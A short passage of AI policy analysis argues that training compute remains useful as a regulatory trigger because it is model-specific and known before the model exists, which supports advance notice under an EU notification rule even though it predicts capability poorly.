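The best remaining argument for training compute as a trigger is that it is the only measure in the table that is both specific to a model and available before the model exists. Spending plans are also available early, but a regulator can't tell from them which model to examine or when it will be ready. Training compute is therefore useful for advance notice, as under the EU's notification rule, even when it is a poor predictor of how capable the model will be.
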